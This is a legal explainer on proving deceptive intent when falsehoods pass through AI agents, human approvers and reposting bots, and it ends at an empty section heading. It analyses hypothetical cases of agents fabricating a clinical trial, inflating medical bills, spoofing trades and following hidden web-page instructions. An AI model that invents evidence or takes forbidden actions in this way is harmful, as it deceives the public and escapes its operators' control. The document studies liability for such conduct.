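# Proving deceptive intent when content passes through AI agents, reposting bots and human approvals

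## The layers of an AI content pipeline and the mental states the law asks about

Proving deceptive intent means showing that a person who helped spread a falsehood knew it was false or wanted to mislead. In the United States, prosecutors must prove this for fraud and many election offences, and public figures who sue for defamation must prove something similar. These rules developed around letters, newspapers and account books, which were written by people. Much content now reaches the public through a pipeline of people and programs. Someone states a goal, AI software writes and checks the text, someone approves it, and automated accounts repost it. Each of these steps is a layer, and at every layer someone can say that the falsehood came from elsewhere.

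The software at the centre is a model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers (its parameters) developers adjust until its output resembles the patterns in a huge body of training data. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, which returns text that plausibly follows but may be false. When a user asks for clinical trials of an obscure pill, for example, a model may return a sample size, a dosage and a journal for a trial nobody ran. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, points out that the same input can also yield different outputs, so a disputed answer may not come back when an investigator tries again.

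An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a social media account, and set to work towards a goal over many steps. It plans, carries out a step, takes in the result and continues without a new prompt. Legal commentary on Mondaq similarly distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which waits for a prompt, from agents with preset goals, which can act without continuing human input. The operator is the person or firm that sets up and runs an agent or a bot. The provider is the company that supplies the model.

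### An invented example

Suppose a firm sells a dietary supplement. Its manager tells a writing agent to "find the strongest evidence that our product works and get it in front of people". The agent writes posts describing a clinical trial that never took place. A second agent checks the posts and passes them. An employee approves forty posts in one batch, and a contractor's bots repost them.

| Layer | What happened | What the people concerned could truthfully say |
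|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager typed one sentence | The manager did not know that any post would cite an invented trial |
| Generation | The writing agent produced the trial | No person wrote it; the provider did not know what the firm had asked for |
| Checking | The checking agent passed the posts | No person checked them; the staff who set up the agent did not know it had missed anything |
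| Approval and publication | The employee approved forty posts at once | The employee did not know the trial was invented, and took the earlier pass as a sign that the posts were sound |
| Reposting | The contractor's bots spread the posts | The contractor did not know what the posts claimed or how the firm had made them |

All of these statements can be true together. Just Security describes the result as a potential accountability gap, with real victims and no obvious person to punish. But a manager who was counting on the agent to make something up would give the same answers. Under an old legal rule, someone who commits an offence through an unwitting intermediary, known as an innocent agent, can be personally guilty of it, but the rule still requires a guilty mind somewhere in the chain.

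### Four questions that people run together

Proving deceptive intent involves asking whether the content was false, who or what caused it, who ran the system, and what that person knew or wanted. Evidence that settles one of these questions often has no bearing on the others.

Falsity is easy to prove in the example, but it is little evidence of blame. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a newspaper had printed an advertisement with several errors, including a claim that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times when he had been arrested four times. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the evidence showed negligence at most, and it reversed a half-million-dollar judgment.

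Cause is harder to establish. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for civil liability when agents do harm, considers an agent that drifts into self-harm content during a conversation. The log shows no explicit or implied instruction from the user that leads there, so the framework attributes the harmful step to the agent and holds the developer liable for a design defect. The supplement firm's log might look similar, with the trial appearing first in the agent's output and nowhere in what the manager typed. The comparison is weaker than it seems, though, because an invented trial serves the manager's stated goal, whereas the self-harm content served nothing the user had asked for.

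*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. That company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. Identifying the account would still not show what its owner intended. The paper distinguishes benign operators, whose agents misread a goal or pick up hidden instructions from a web page, from malicious ones, who deploy an agent to cause harm. In the supplement example, the firm operates its agents and the contractor operates the bots, and their names alone would not show whether either was benign or malicious.

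The Mondaq commentary gives a hypothetical case that isolates the last question. A struggling hospital sets up an agent to submit its bills, with orders to maximise receipts and to avoid breaking the law. After some months the agent begins to assign inaccurate codes that inflate what the government pays. The hospital's own agent has made the bills false, yet the commentary concludes that no human acted "knowingly" or "willfully", as the health-care fraud statute requires, and that the people involved were negligent at worst. That conclusion holds only because nobody in the hypothetical noticed. A finance director who watched receipts jump, had a fair idea why and let the agent carry on would be in a different position. Most of the work in a real case is establishing whether the director noticed and suspected the cause.

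### The ladder of mental states

Mens rea is the mental state that an offence requires. American lawyers usually describe it using the terms of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, drafted the Code for legislatures to copy. H2O's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*, part of an open legal casebook, explains that the Code is not itself a law, but many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. The text in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) follows the Code almost word for word. According to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, the aim was to get rid of terms like "maliciously" or "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The Code replaces them with four terms, ordered from most to least blameworthy.

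A person acts *purposely* when they consciously aim to behave in the forbidden way or to cause the forbidden result. The manager acted purposely if the instruction was meant to put a made-up study in front of customers. A conditional purpose normally counts too, so "if you can't find a trial, write one" would be enough.

A person acts *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is of the forbidden kind or that the relevant facts exist. If the offence requires a particular result, they must be aware that the result is practically certain. If the manager read the drafts, was aware that there had been no trial and let the posts go out anyway, they acted knowingly, even if they wished the evidence were real.

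*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. A manager would be reckless if they had seen invented studies in earlier batches and sent the same instruction again without having anyone look up the citations.

A person is *negligent* when they should have seen a risk of that kind but did not, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. An example is a manager who never thought that an agent might make up a trial, when any reasonable person in that job would have.

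Recklessness differs from negligence in whether the manager was aware of the risk, and the usual evidence of awareness is a warning. Just Security recounts the prosecution of Marjorie Knoller, whom a jury convicted after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, and she had repeatedly been advised to muzzle the dogs. Warnings do not guarantee a conviction. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.

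The Code also requires lawyers to apply these terms to each element of an offence separately, which people often overlook when they discuss what operators "intended". The manager wanted the posts to reach the public and so acted with purpose as to publication, but may have been merely negligent, or not at fault at all, as to whether the posts were true. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough for a conviction unless the legislature has provided for it.

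*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating the goal that people build into a system as a proxy for their mental state. Under that approach, a system designed to get around copyright protections is direct evidence of specific intent, while a goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence. The manager's supplement instruction belongs with the second kind, but is milder. On its face, it tells the agent to find evidence, which presupposes that some exists. It also sets no limits, and a prosecutor would want to know whether the manager had reason to think limits were necessary.

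The Code and the Third Circuit's model jury instructions define some of the same words differently. In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. The instructions in the Third Circuit's *Mental States*, written for federal criminal trials in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let jurors find intent from either a conscious desire or awareness that the result is practically certain. The definitions of "wilfully" differ more sharply. Knowledge of the facts normally satisfies it under the Code, while the Third Circuit's general definition requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

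### Scienter, actual malice and honest mistakes

Fraud law uses the term scienter, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as a mental state "embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Ernst & Ernst audited a Chicago brokerage whose president was taking customers' money for escrow accounts that did not exist. He had a rule that only he could open his mail, and the customers argued that a proper audit would have exposed the rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" and expressly did not allege fraud. The Court held that investors cannot recover damages under the main anti-fraud provision of US securities law for negligence alone. It left open whether recklessness might be enough, which some lower courts had already accepted. By analogy, an employee who checks the forty posts poorly has not, for that reason,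 intended to deceive anyone, though a supplement advertisement would fall under different statutes.

Under the actual malice test from *Sullivan*, a public official who sues over a falsehood about official conduct must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the test does not concern spite. Later decisions extended it to other public figures. If one of the forty posts had also accused a well-known senator of taking bribes from a rival supplement maker, the senator would need to prove more than carelessness. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate had read out on television a union member's false charges against a deputy sheriff. He had relied on one man's affidavit, had not checked with people in the union office who might have known, and thought he bore no responsibility because he was only quoting. The Supreme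 Court held that this was not enough to show reckless disregard, because the test was whether he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, not whether a prudent person would have investigated.

That test favors someone who approves posts unread, since it is hard to doubt what one has not read. The majority considered the objection that its rule "puts a premium on ignorance" but kept the rule because fear of liability would also silence accurate criticism of officials. Justice Fortas dissented and would have imposed a duty to check. The majority added that claims of good faith will rarely persuade where the defendant made the story up, or where the story is so improbable that only a reckless person would spread it. The first of these exceptions assumes that whoever made up the story knows it is invented. When a model makes up the story, there is no such person, and the employee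 who passed it on may sincerely believe it.

In *Sullivan*, the *Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that their mere presence did not establish that the newspaper "knew" the advertisement was false, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing it had that state of mind. By the same reasoning, if the writing agent's log records that its search for trials returned nothing, somebody responsible for the posts must have seen the entry or had doubts of their own. The test still stands. According to Quinn, in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, the Court declined to revisit *Sullivan* on 29 June 2026, with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting.

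An honest belief in a falsehood is not an intent to deceive. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the mental state that the offence requires, so an unreasonable mistake can defeat a charge that depends on knowledge and still leave the person negligent. But a sincere opinion can still create liability. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) summarises the ruling that an opinion in a securities registration statement is not an untrue statement just because it later proves wrong, but can create liability if the issuer did not hold it sincerely or left out material facts about how it had looked into the matter. The manager who sincerely writes "we believe the science supports us" may still mislead readers by implying that somebody has examined the science.

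### Inferring a state of mind, and how sure a court must be

Nobody can observe intent, so courts infer it. The Third Circuit instructions allow jurors to consider what defendants said, what they did and failed to do, and the surrounding circumstances. Prompt logs, which record what people typed to a model and what it answered, are a new source of evidence about what defendants said. Jurors may also infer, but cannot be told they must, that a person intended the natural and probable consequences of acts done knowingly. This inference is less secure for someone who sends one sentence to an agent whose output varies from run to run than for someone who fires into a crowd. In the agent's case, its strength depends on how often such instructions produce invented trials and on whether the manager had any idea that they do. Wilful blindness, where a person believes a fact is probably true and deliberately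 avoids confirming it, counts as knowledge.

Motive is also separate from intent. The manager wanted sales, as nearly every manager does. Under the same instructions, jurors may use motive to help find intent, but a bad motive alone does not establish guilt, and a good one does not disprove it.

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. Prosecutors must prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court described clear and convincing evidence as an intermediate standard in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Public figures suing for defamation must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, as Justice Stevens restated in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989).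 Many states also require it in civil fraud suits.

Courts do not attach percentages to these standards, but a rough number illustrates how they differ. Suppose the evidence makes it about 60 per cent likely that the manager knew the trial was invented. A customer suing on the balance of probabilities would win on that point, the senator would probably lose, and a prosecutor certainly should lose.

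## How existing law carries intent through intermediaries

People committed fraud through clerks, couriers and companies long before they used software, so courts already have rules for deciding when one person is responsible for what someone else did or knew. Lawyers call this imputation. Some rules attribute an unwitting helper's act to the person who planned it, and others attribute an employee's guilty mind to the employer. Almost all of them require at least one person to have had a guilty mind. The exception, which combines what several employees knew, is the rule courts are most reluctant to apply.

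### Innocent agents

Under section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who has the mental state an offence requires is guilty of it if they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the forbidden act. The classic example is an English case, *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead and gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, saying it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son later gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, although neither the nurse nor the boy had followed her plan.

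An operator who wants a particular lie to circulate is in much the same position. If the supplement firm's manager had typed "make up a trial that shows our product works", it would be no defense that the agent chose the sample size and the journal, or posted the result on a site the manager did not have in mind.

The rule's wording causes a small difficulty because the Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a company or other association, which leaves out software agents. A prosecutor can avoid the problem by treating the agent as a tool, which makes its output the manager's own act. Coco (2026) reports in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that most scholars in that field take this view and place responsibility on the "human behind the machine". US federal law reaches the same result more directly. Section 2(b) of title 18 of the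 US Code punishes anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves, no matter who or what carries it out.

Proving the mental state is the larger difficulty. Coco separates violations that people commit with AI from violations by an AI system acting autonomously and unpredictably. Some scholars call the second kind "hard AI crimes" if nobody can trace them to a person's wrongful act. The manager who typed "find the strongest evidence" may have caused something similar, a false post that nobody intended.

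Prosecutors could try to narrow the gap by arguing from what the manager knew would happen. According to Coco, some scholars would hold people criminally responsible if they know that a criminal consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", for instance because they have moved a system into a setting where it predictably fails. This argument is strong against a manager who knew that nobody had run a trial of the product, because an agent ordered to produce trial evidence could then only report that there was none or make something up. It is weak against a manager who believed that trials existed.

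American fraud law already uses a looser version of this reasoning for one element of the offence. In *Pereira v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that a swindler "causes" the use of the mails if they know that a mailing will follow in the ordinary course of business, or could reasonably foresee it. So the firm's electronic communications can count even if the supplement manager did not plan each post. Foreseeability does not prove intent to defraud, which is a separate element.

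### Helping and agreeing

Aiding and abetting covers people who help someone else commit an offence. Under the Code, the helper must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. Just Security describes the usual federal requirement similarly, as an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, so merely knowing about the crime is not enough.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) shows that knowledge alone can fall far short of establishing liability. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting a terrorist act by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was recruiting and raising money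 on their platforms, that recommendation algorithms had matched its material with receptive users, and that the companies had done too little to remove it.

The Court agreed that the family had alleged both that the Islamic State committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some part in its enterprise. It still unanimously rejected the claim, because aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had treated the group like any other user, the algorithms recommended content regardless of what it was, and the family mostly alleged a failure to act. The Court also approved a sliding scale in which judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other.

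Just Security compares two criminal cases about businesses that served criminals. One involved Backpage, a classified-advertising site that the Justice Department seized in 2018. Prosecutors alleged that its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from prostitution advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and capped the number of reports the site sent to a national child-protection centre. Its chief executive and sales director pleaded guilty and testified for the government. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, whom it convicted only of a money-laundering offence.

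Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with distributing controlled drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after warnings from drug regulators and Congress. Judge Charles Breyer doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended illegal distribution. He asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt regularly with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The government dropped the charges four days into the trial.

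Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it was for criminals specifically or for all customers, and how far the business had adapted its operations to the crime. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels the same way as everyone else's.

More recent Supreme Court rulings take a similar approach. In 2025 the Court ended Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. Congressional Digest's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* excerpts the unanimous opinion, which found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted dealers' unlawful sales to traffickers. In March 2026 the Court ruled that record companies could not hold an internet provider liable for its customers' piracy, although the provider had received more than 160,000 infringement notices. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows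 Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a copyright owner must now show that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, either by inducing the infringement or by selling a service "tailored to infringement". All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but two did not join the majority's reasoning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

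These cases protect the company that supplies a general-purpose model, but a model also removes a kind of evidence that the Backpage prosecution relied on. Backpage's editors could not rewrite an advertisement without reading it, so the detail of their help was evidence of what they knew. A model can write an entire fake medical trial, which is more detailed help than any Backpage editor gave, without anyone at the provider seeing the request. On the sliding scale from *Taamneh*, the provider would have given a great deal of assistance with almost no knowledge. A court would probably not let the assistance make up for the missing knowledge, because the scale measures conscious participation and the provider's staff were not conscious of the fraud. The answer would change if they had tuned or marketed a model for producing fake medical evidence.

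Accomplice liability also requires a principal, meaning someone who commits the offence. If the manager, the employee and the contractor all lacked an intent to deceive, nobody committed fraud, and the provider cannot be an accomplice to it.

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit an offence, and each member must join it knowingly and want the offence to happen. Federal courts require at least two genuine conspirators, so an agreement with an undercover officer who is pretending does not count. By the same reasoning, a manager cannot conspire with a software agent.

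Jurors can infer an agreement from how people behaved. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could use, and the Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiring with him. A contractor who reposts whatever arrives, at a standard price, looks more like FedEx than like the drug company. If the firm paid extra for bots that posed as satisfied customers, the firm and the contractor agreed to deceive readers about who was speaking. That agreement could support a separate charge, but it would not show that the contractor knew anything about the trial.

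### Deliberate ignorance

Under the rule of wilful blindness, deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. The leading account of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and issued a favourable opinion. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent.

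The Court held that SEB had to prove knowledge and that wilful blindness would satisfy the requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if it personally thinks it highly probable that a fact is true and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The justices rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too loose because it covered people who had made no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. The Court could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed other than to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

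In the supplement firm, the checking agent could fill the same role as the lawyer. If a manager asks it to review only tone and spelling, or gives it no way to look up citations, its approval is worth about as much as the lawyer's letter. The weak check is incriminating only if the manager limited it to avoid finding out what a proper one would show. Many managers would set up a poor check because they did not know how to set up a good one.

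Both halves of the test become harder to apply when a model writes the content. The first half requires a belief about a particular fact, but people who use these models usually know only in general terms that the models make things up. Suppose each post has a 5 per cent chance of containing an invented citation, and the errors are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of forty posts contains one is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87 per cent. An employee who understood both figures would believe it highly probable that the batch contained a falsehood, but would not believe that of any single post. *Global-Tech* involved one product and one patent, so the Court had no reason to say which belief matters. A prosecutor would try to charge the campaign as a single scheme, and the defence would insist that each post be considered separately.

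The second half of the test requires deliberate steps to stay ignorant. Pentalpha had to take such steps to keep its lawyer uninformed, but a manager who delegates to an agent stays ignorant without taking any. Doing nothing about a known risk might have been enough under the looser test that the Court rejected. A prosecutor now needs evidence of a deliberate act, such as the manager switching off a citation check after it had started to flag problems.

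Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that someone can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it is not. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge excludes a person who actually believes the fact does not exist, which could protect an employee who took the checking agent's pass at face value. Kennedy also thought that the same evidence would often prove actual knowledge by ordinary inference, and he complained that the Court had apparently endorsed the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. Others saw the ruling as a restraint on prosecutors. Savage and McCrary (2012) argue in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* that the Court's framing gave the doctrine "much-needed limitations".

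### Passing on someone else's falsehood

Two Supreme Court decisions on securities fraud separate the person who makes a false statement from the person who spreads it. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued a management company whose staff had helped prepare allegedly misleading prospectuses for several mutual funds. The Court held, five to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The funds were legally separate from the company and had that authority, so the company had not made the statements. The majority compared the company to a speechwriter, whose words belong to whoever delivers the speech.

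The speechwriter comparison suits AI-written text well, perhaps better than it suited the management company, because the writing agent has no interest of its own in the speech. The firm that publishes the posts under its name is their maker. Even if the firm lets its agent publish without anyone's approval, it still decides whether the agent runs, and a court would probably treat that as ultimate authority. The offence also requires that the maker had scienter.

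The contractor's bots repost content over which the contractor has no such authority. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed much of the gap that *Janus* had left for people in that position. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker at a brokerage, emailed two prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew it had recently written those assets off. His boss had supplied the wording. The Court accepted that Lorenzo had not "made" the statements, but held by six votes to two that knowingly sending them with intent to defraud violated other parts of the same rule, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

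Lorenzo did not contest the finding about his state of mind in the Supreme Court, which considered only his conduct. The majority added that liability would usually be inappropriate for people who play only a small part in passing on a message, such as a mailroom clerk. Most bot operators who repost unread material would claim a similarly minor role. That argument fails once someone shows them that a post is false and they leave the bots running to spread it further. Justice Thomas, who had written *Janus*, dissented, arguing that the decision made *Janus* a dead letter because nearly anyone who passes on a falsehood could now be a primary violator.

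Both cases interpret a securities regulation, so they would apply directly only if the supplement posts promoted the firm's shares. In an ordinary consumer fraud case, lawyers would cite them by analogy.

### When a firm has a guilty mind

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an American company is criminally liable for offences that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, as Just Security explains. The foundational case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which a railway and its assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates to favoured customers. A company can be liable even if it had forbidden the conduct. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for a purchasing agent's threat to a supplier, although the agent had acted against instructions.

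If the supplement manager had the necessary intent, the firm would therefore be guilty too. The case is harder if only the agent misbehaved. Just Security expects courts to ask whether an AI agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and intended to benefit the company. The writing agent plainly stayed within its job, but it is hard to see how a prosecutor would prove its intent. Mondaq quotes a 2009 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". A court could get around this by treating the agent as if it were human, but Mondaq points out that the agent's decision-making would still be mostly opaque to anyone examining that fictional intent.

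*Respondeat superior* makes a firm liable for what its staff do, but it does not make a manager personally guilty of what the firm or its software did. According to Mondaq, constitutional due process generally forbids imprisoning people for acts they did not commit, direct, assist or know about.

Prosecutors who cannot find one guilty employee sometimes argue for collective knowledge, which means adding together what several employees knew. The case usually cited is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time presenting several cheques for smaller amounts to a single teller. The bank did not report the withdrawals, although the law required it to report cash transactions above $10,000. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, "the bank knows them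 all". The First Circuit approved, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and should not escape liability by doing so. The violations also had to be wilful, and on that point the court relied on what individual employees had done and on the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

In the supplement firm, a technician who never saw the posts might have noticed that the agent's search for trials returned nothing. The employee who approved the posts saw that they cited a trial but didn't see the search results. Their combined knowledge amounts to knowing that the trial is invented, though neither of them knew it.

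Where the law requires guilty knowledge, many courts will not combine several employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out a verdict under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud on the government, because the judge had let jurors do this. The objection is that innocent facts known to different employees do not amount to a lie unless someone connects them.

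Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), took a middle course. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He wrote that one could infer corporate scienter without naming the guilty executive, because officials who knew the statement was false must have approved something so dramatic. That inference depends on human approval, so a false claim that an agent published by itself gives much less reason to assume that an executive knew. Counting the contents of the agent's log as part of the firm's knowledge would go further than the First Circuit did in *Bank of New England*, where the jurors were adding up what human beings knew.

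British law traditionally made it harder to convict a company, because the identification doctrine required prosecutors to prove the mental state of its "directing mind and will", normally a director or a very senior officer. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheaper packs had run out, and the branch manager had failed to notice. The House of Lords held that a branch manager was too junior to count as the company, and Tesco escaped conviction.

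Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for listed economic offences, including fraud. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of a listed offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in running all or a substantial part of the business. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 contained a clause extending the relaxed rule to every offence, which would matter mostly for harmful content that is not fraudulent, such as harassment. The supplement firm's manager might well be senior enough, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager committed fraud, because the reform only widened the group of people whose guilt can be attributed to the company.

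### Programs that do as they are told

Courts have already dealt with automated systems that acted faster than people could follow. In the best-known criminal case, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), the software's design was itself strong evidence of intent.

Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs from a designer, Jeremiah Park. To sell high, the software placed a small sell order above the market price and then large buy orders, which made demand look stronger than it was. The price rose, the small order went through, and the software cancelled the large ones. It then did the reverse to buy back at a lower price. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011. This practice is called spoofing, and the offence requires that the trader, when placing the orders, intended to cancel them.

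Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds, when part of a large order was filled, or when the small orders were complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of the small orders were filled but only 0.08 per cent of the large ones. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court answered that lawful traders cancel when a later event gives them a reason, whereas Coscia never wanted the large orders to be filled. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but upheld the conviction on the evidence as a whole.

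In a hypothetical from Mondaq, a trading firm tells its AI agent to maximise returns and obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a US Code from before Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010, so the agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. Its trading record could look much like Coscia's, but there would be no request for a decoy and no cancellation rules to carry it out. Statistics can show that a system behaves deceptively, but in *Coscia*, Park's testimony and the design of the programs connected the behaviour to a person.

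The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with a civil version of the problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and an oversight during a password change cut its software off from outside price data. On 19 April 2017 the exchange automatically closed out two customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. That price came from B2C2's software, which offered ether at about 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had set that price as a fallback for when the software had too little market data. Quoine cancelled the thirteen trades. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of the customers' mistake.

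No human knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time. The trial judge had focused on what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part of the program, according to an extract in *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, an article from SCL, a British technology-law society. The appeal judges agreed that the programmer's state of mind was what mattered, but extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone who discovered an error later and left the program running to profit from it would escape the consequences.

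The majority also accepted that programmers cannot foresee everything, and did not require Boonen to have foreseen this particular breakdown. The judges considered whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had no such knowledge and no sinister motive, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

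Both decisions depend on the program closely following what the programmer wrote. The Singapore judges stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and that it could not develop its own responses. They could therefore trace the trade back to a figure Boonen had chosen. By contrast, nobody at the supplement firm chose the invented trial. A model generated it from a manager's one-line instruction. The provider's engineers, who trained the model for general use, had never heard of the product, and the manager does not know how the model works.

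An operator can often configure a model to give the same or nearly the same answer each time, but that answer would still not be one that anyone had specified. So randomness is not really the obstacle, although the Singapore court's definition might suggest it is.

The Singapore approach remains useful for pipelines because it covers knowledge of a type of error, including knowledge gained after launch. For the supplement firm, the questions would be whether the manager knew that such instructions tend to produce invented evidence, and whether the manager later learned of an invention and let the posts continue. But the approach comes from one country's contract law, where cases are decided on the balance of probabilities. Even if both answers were yes, an American prosecutor would still need to prove intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt.

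### The supplement firm, layer by layer

Suppose prosecutors charge the people in the supplement example with wire fraud, the federal offence of using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property. The offence requires an intent to defraud, and many federal courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of it. In those courts, prosecutors would not have to prove that a defendant knew the claims were false.

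The outcome depends largely on whether the manager is guilty. If so, the agents are treated as tools, the firm is liable through its employee, and prosecutors can look for accomplices among the others. If not, the rules for innocent agents and accomplices don't apply, because they require a guilty person, unless someone further along the pipeline knew the truth. The table assumes, as in the original example, that everyone's denial is true. Its results are predictions, since the example is invented and courts have rarely had to apply these rules to agents.

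| Layer | What prosecutors would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (the manager) | The manager wanted invented evidence, knew the agent would produce it, was wilfully blind, or was recklessly indifferent to the truth | Acquittal on the one-line instruction alone. A conviction becomes realistic if the manager knew that no trial existed or had seen earlier inventions |
| Generation (the provider) | Someone committed the fraud, and the provider's staff consciously helped it succeed | No liability for supplying a general-purpose model |
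| Checking (the staff who set up the checking agent) | They thought false citations highly probable and designed the check to miss them, or consciously helped someone else's fraud | No conviction. A poor check is negligence at most |
| Approval and publication (the employee) | The employee knew of the invention, or strongly suspected it and avoided looking, or did not care whether the posts were true | Probably an acquittal, because the employee relied on the earlier pass. Recklessness is arguable if earlier batches had contained inventions |
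| Reposting (the contractor) | The contractor knew the trial was false and spread it to mislead, or agreed with the firm to defraud customers | No liability for the trial. Possible liability for a separate deception if the bots posed as customers |
| The firm as a whole | At least one employee committed the offence within the scope of the job and partly for the firm's benefit. Failing that, a court willing to combine employees' knowledge | The same result as for the manager or employee. If neither is guilty, probably an acquittal |

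## Legal theories for AI agents whose operators did not direct the act

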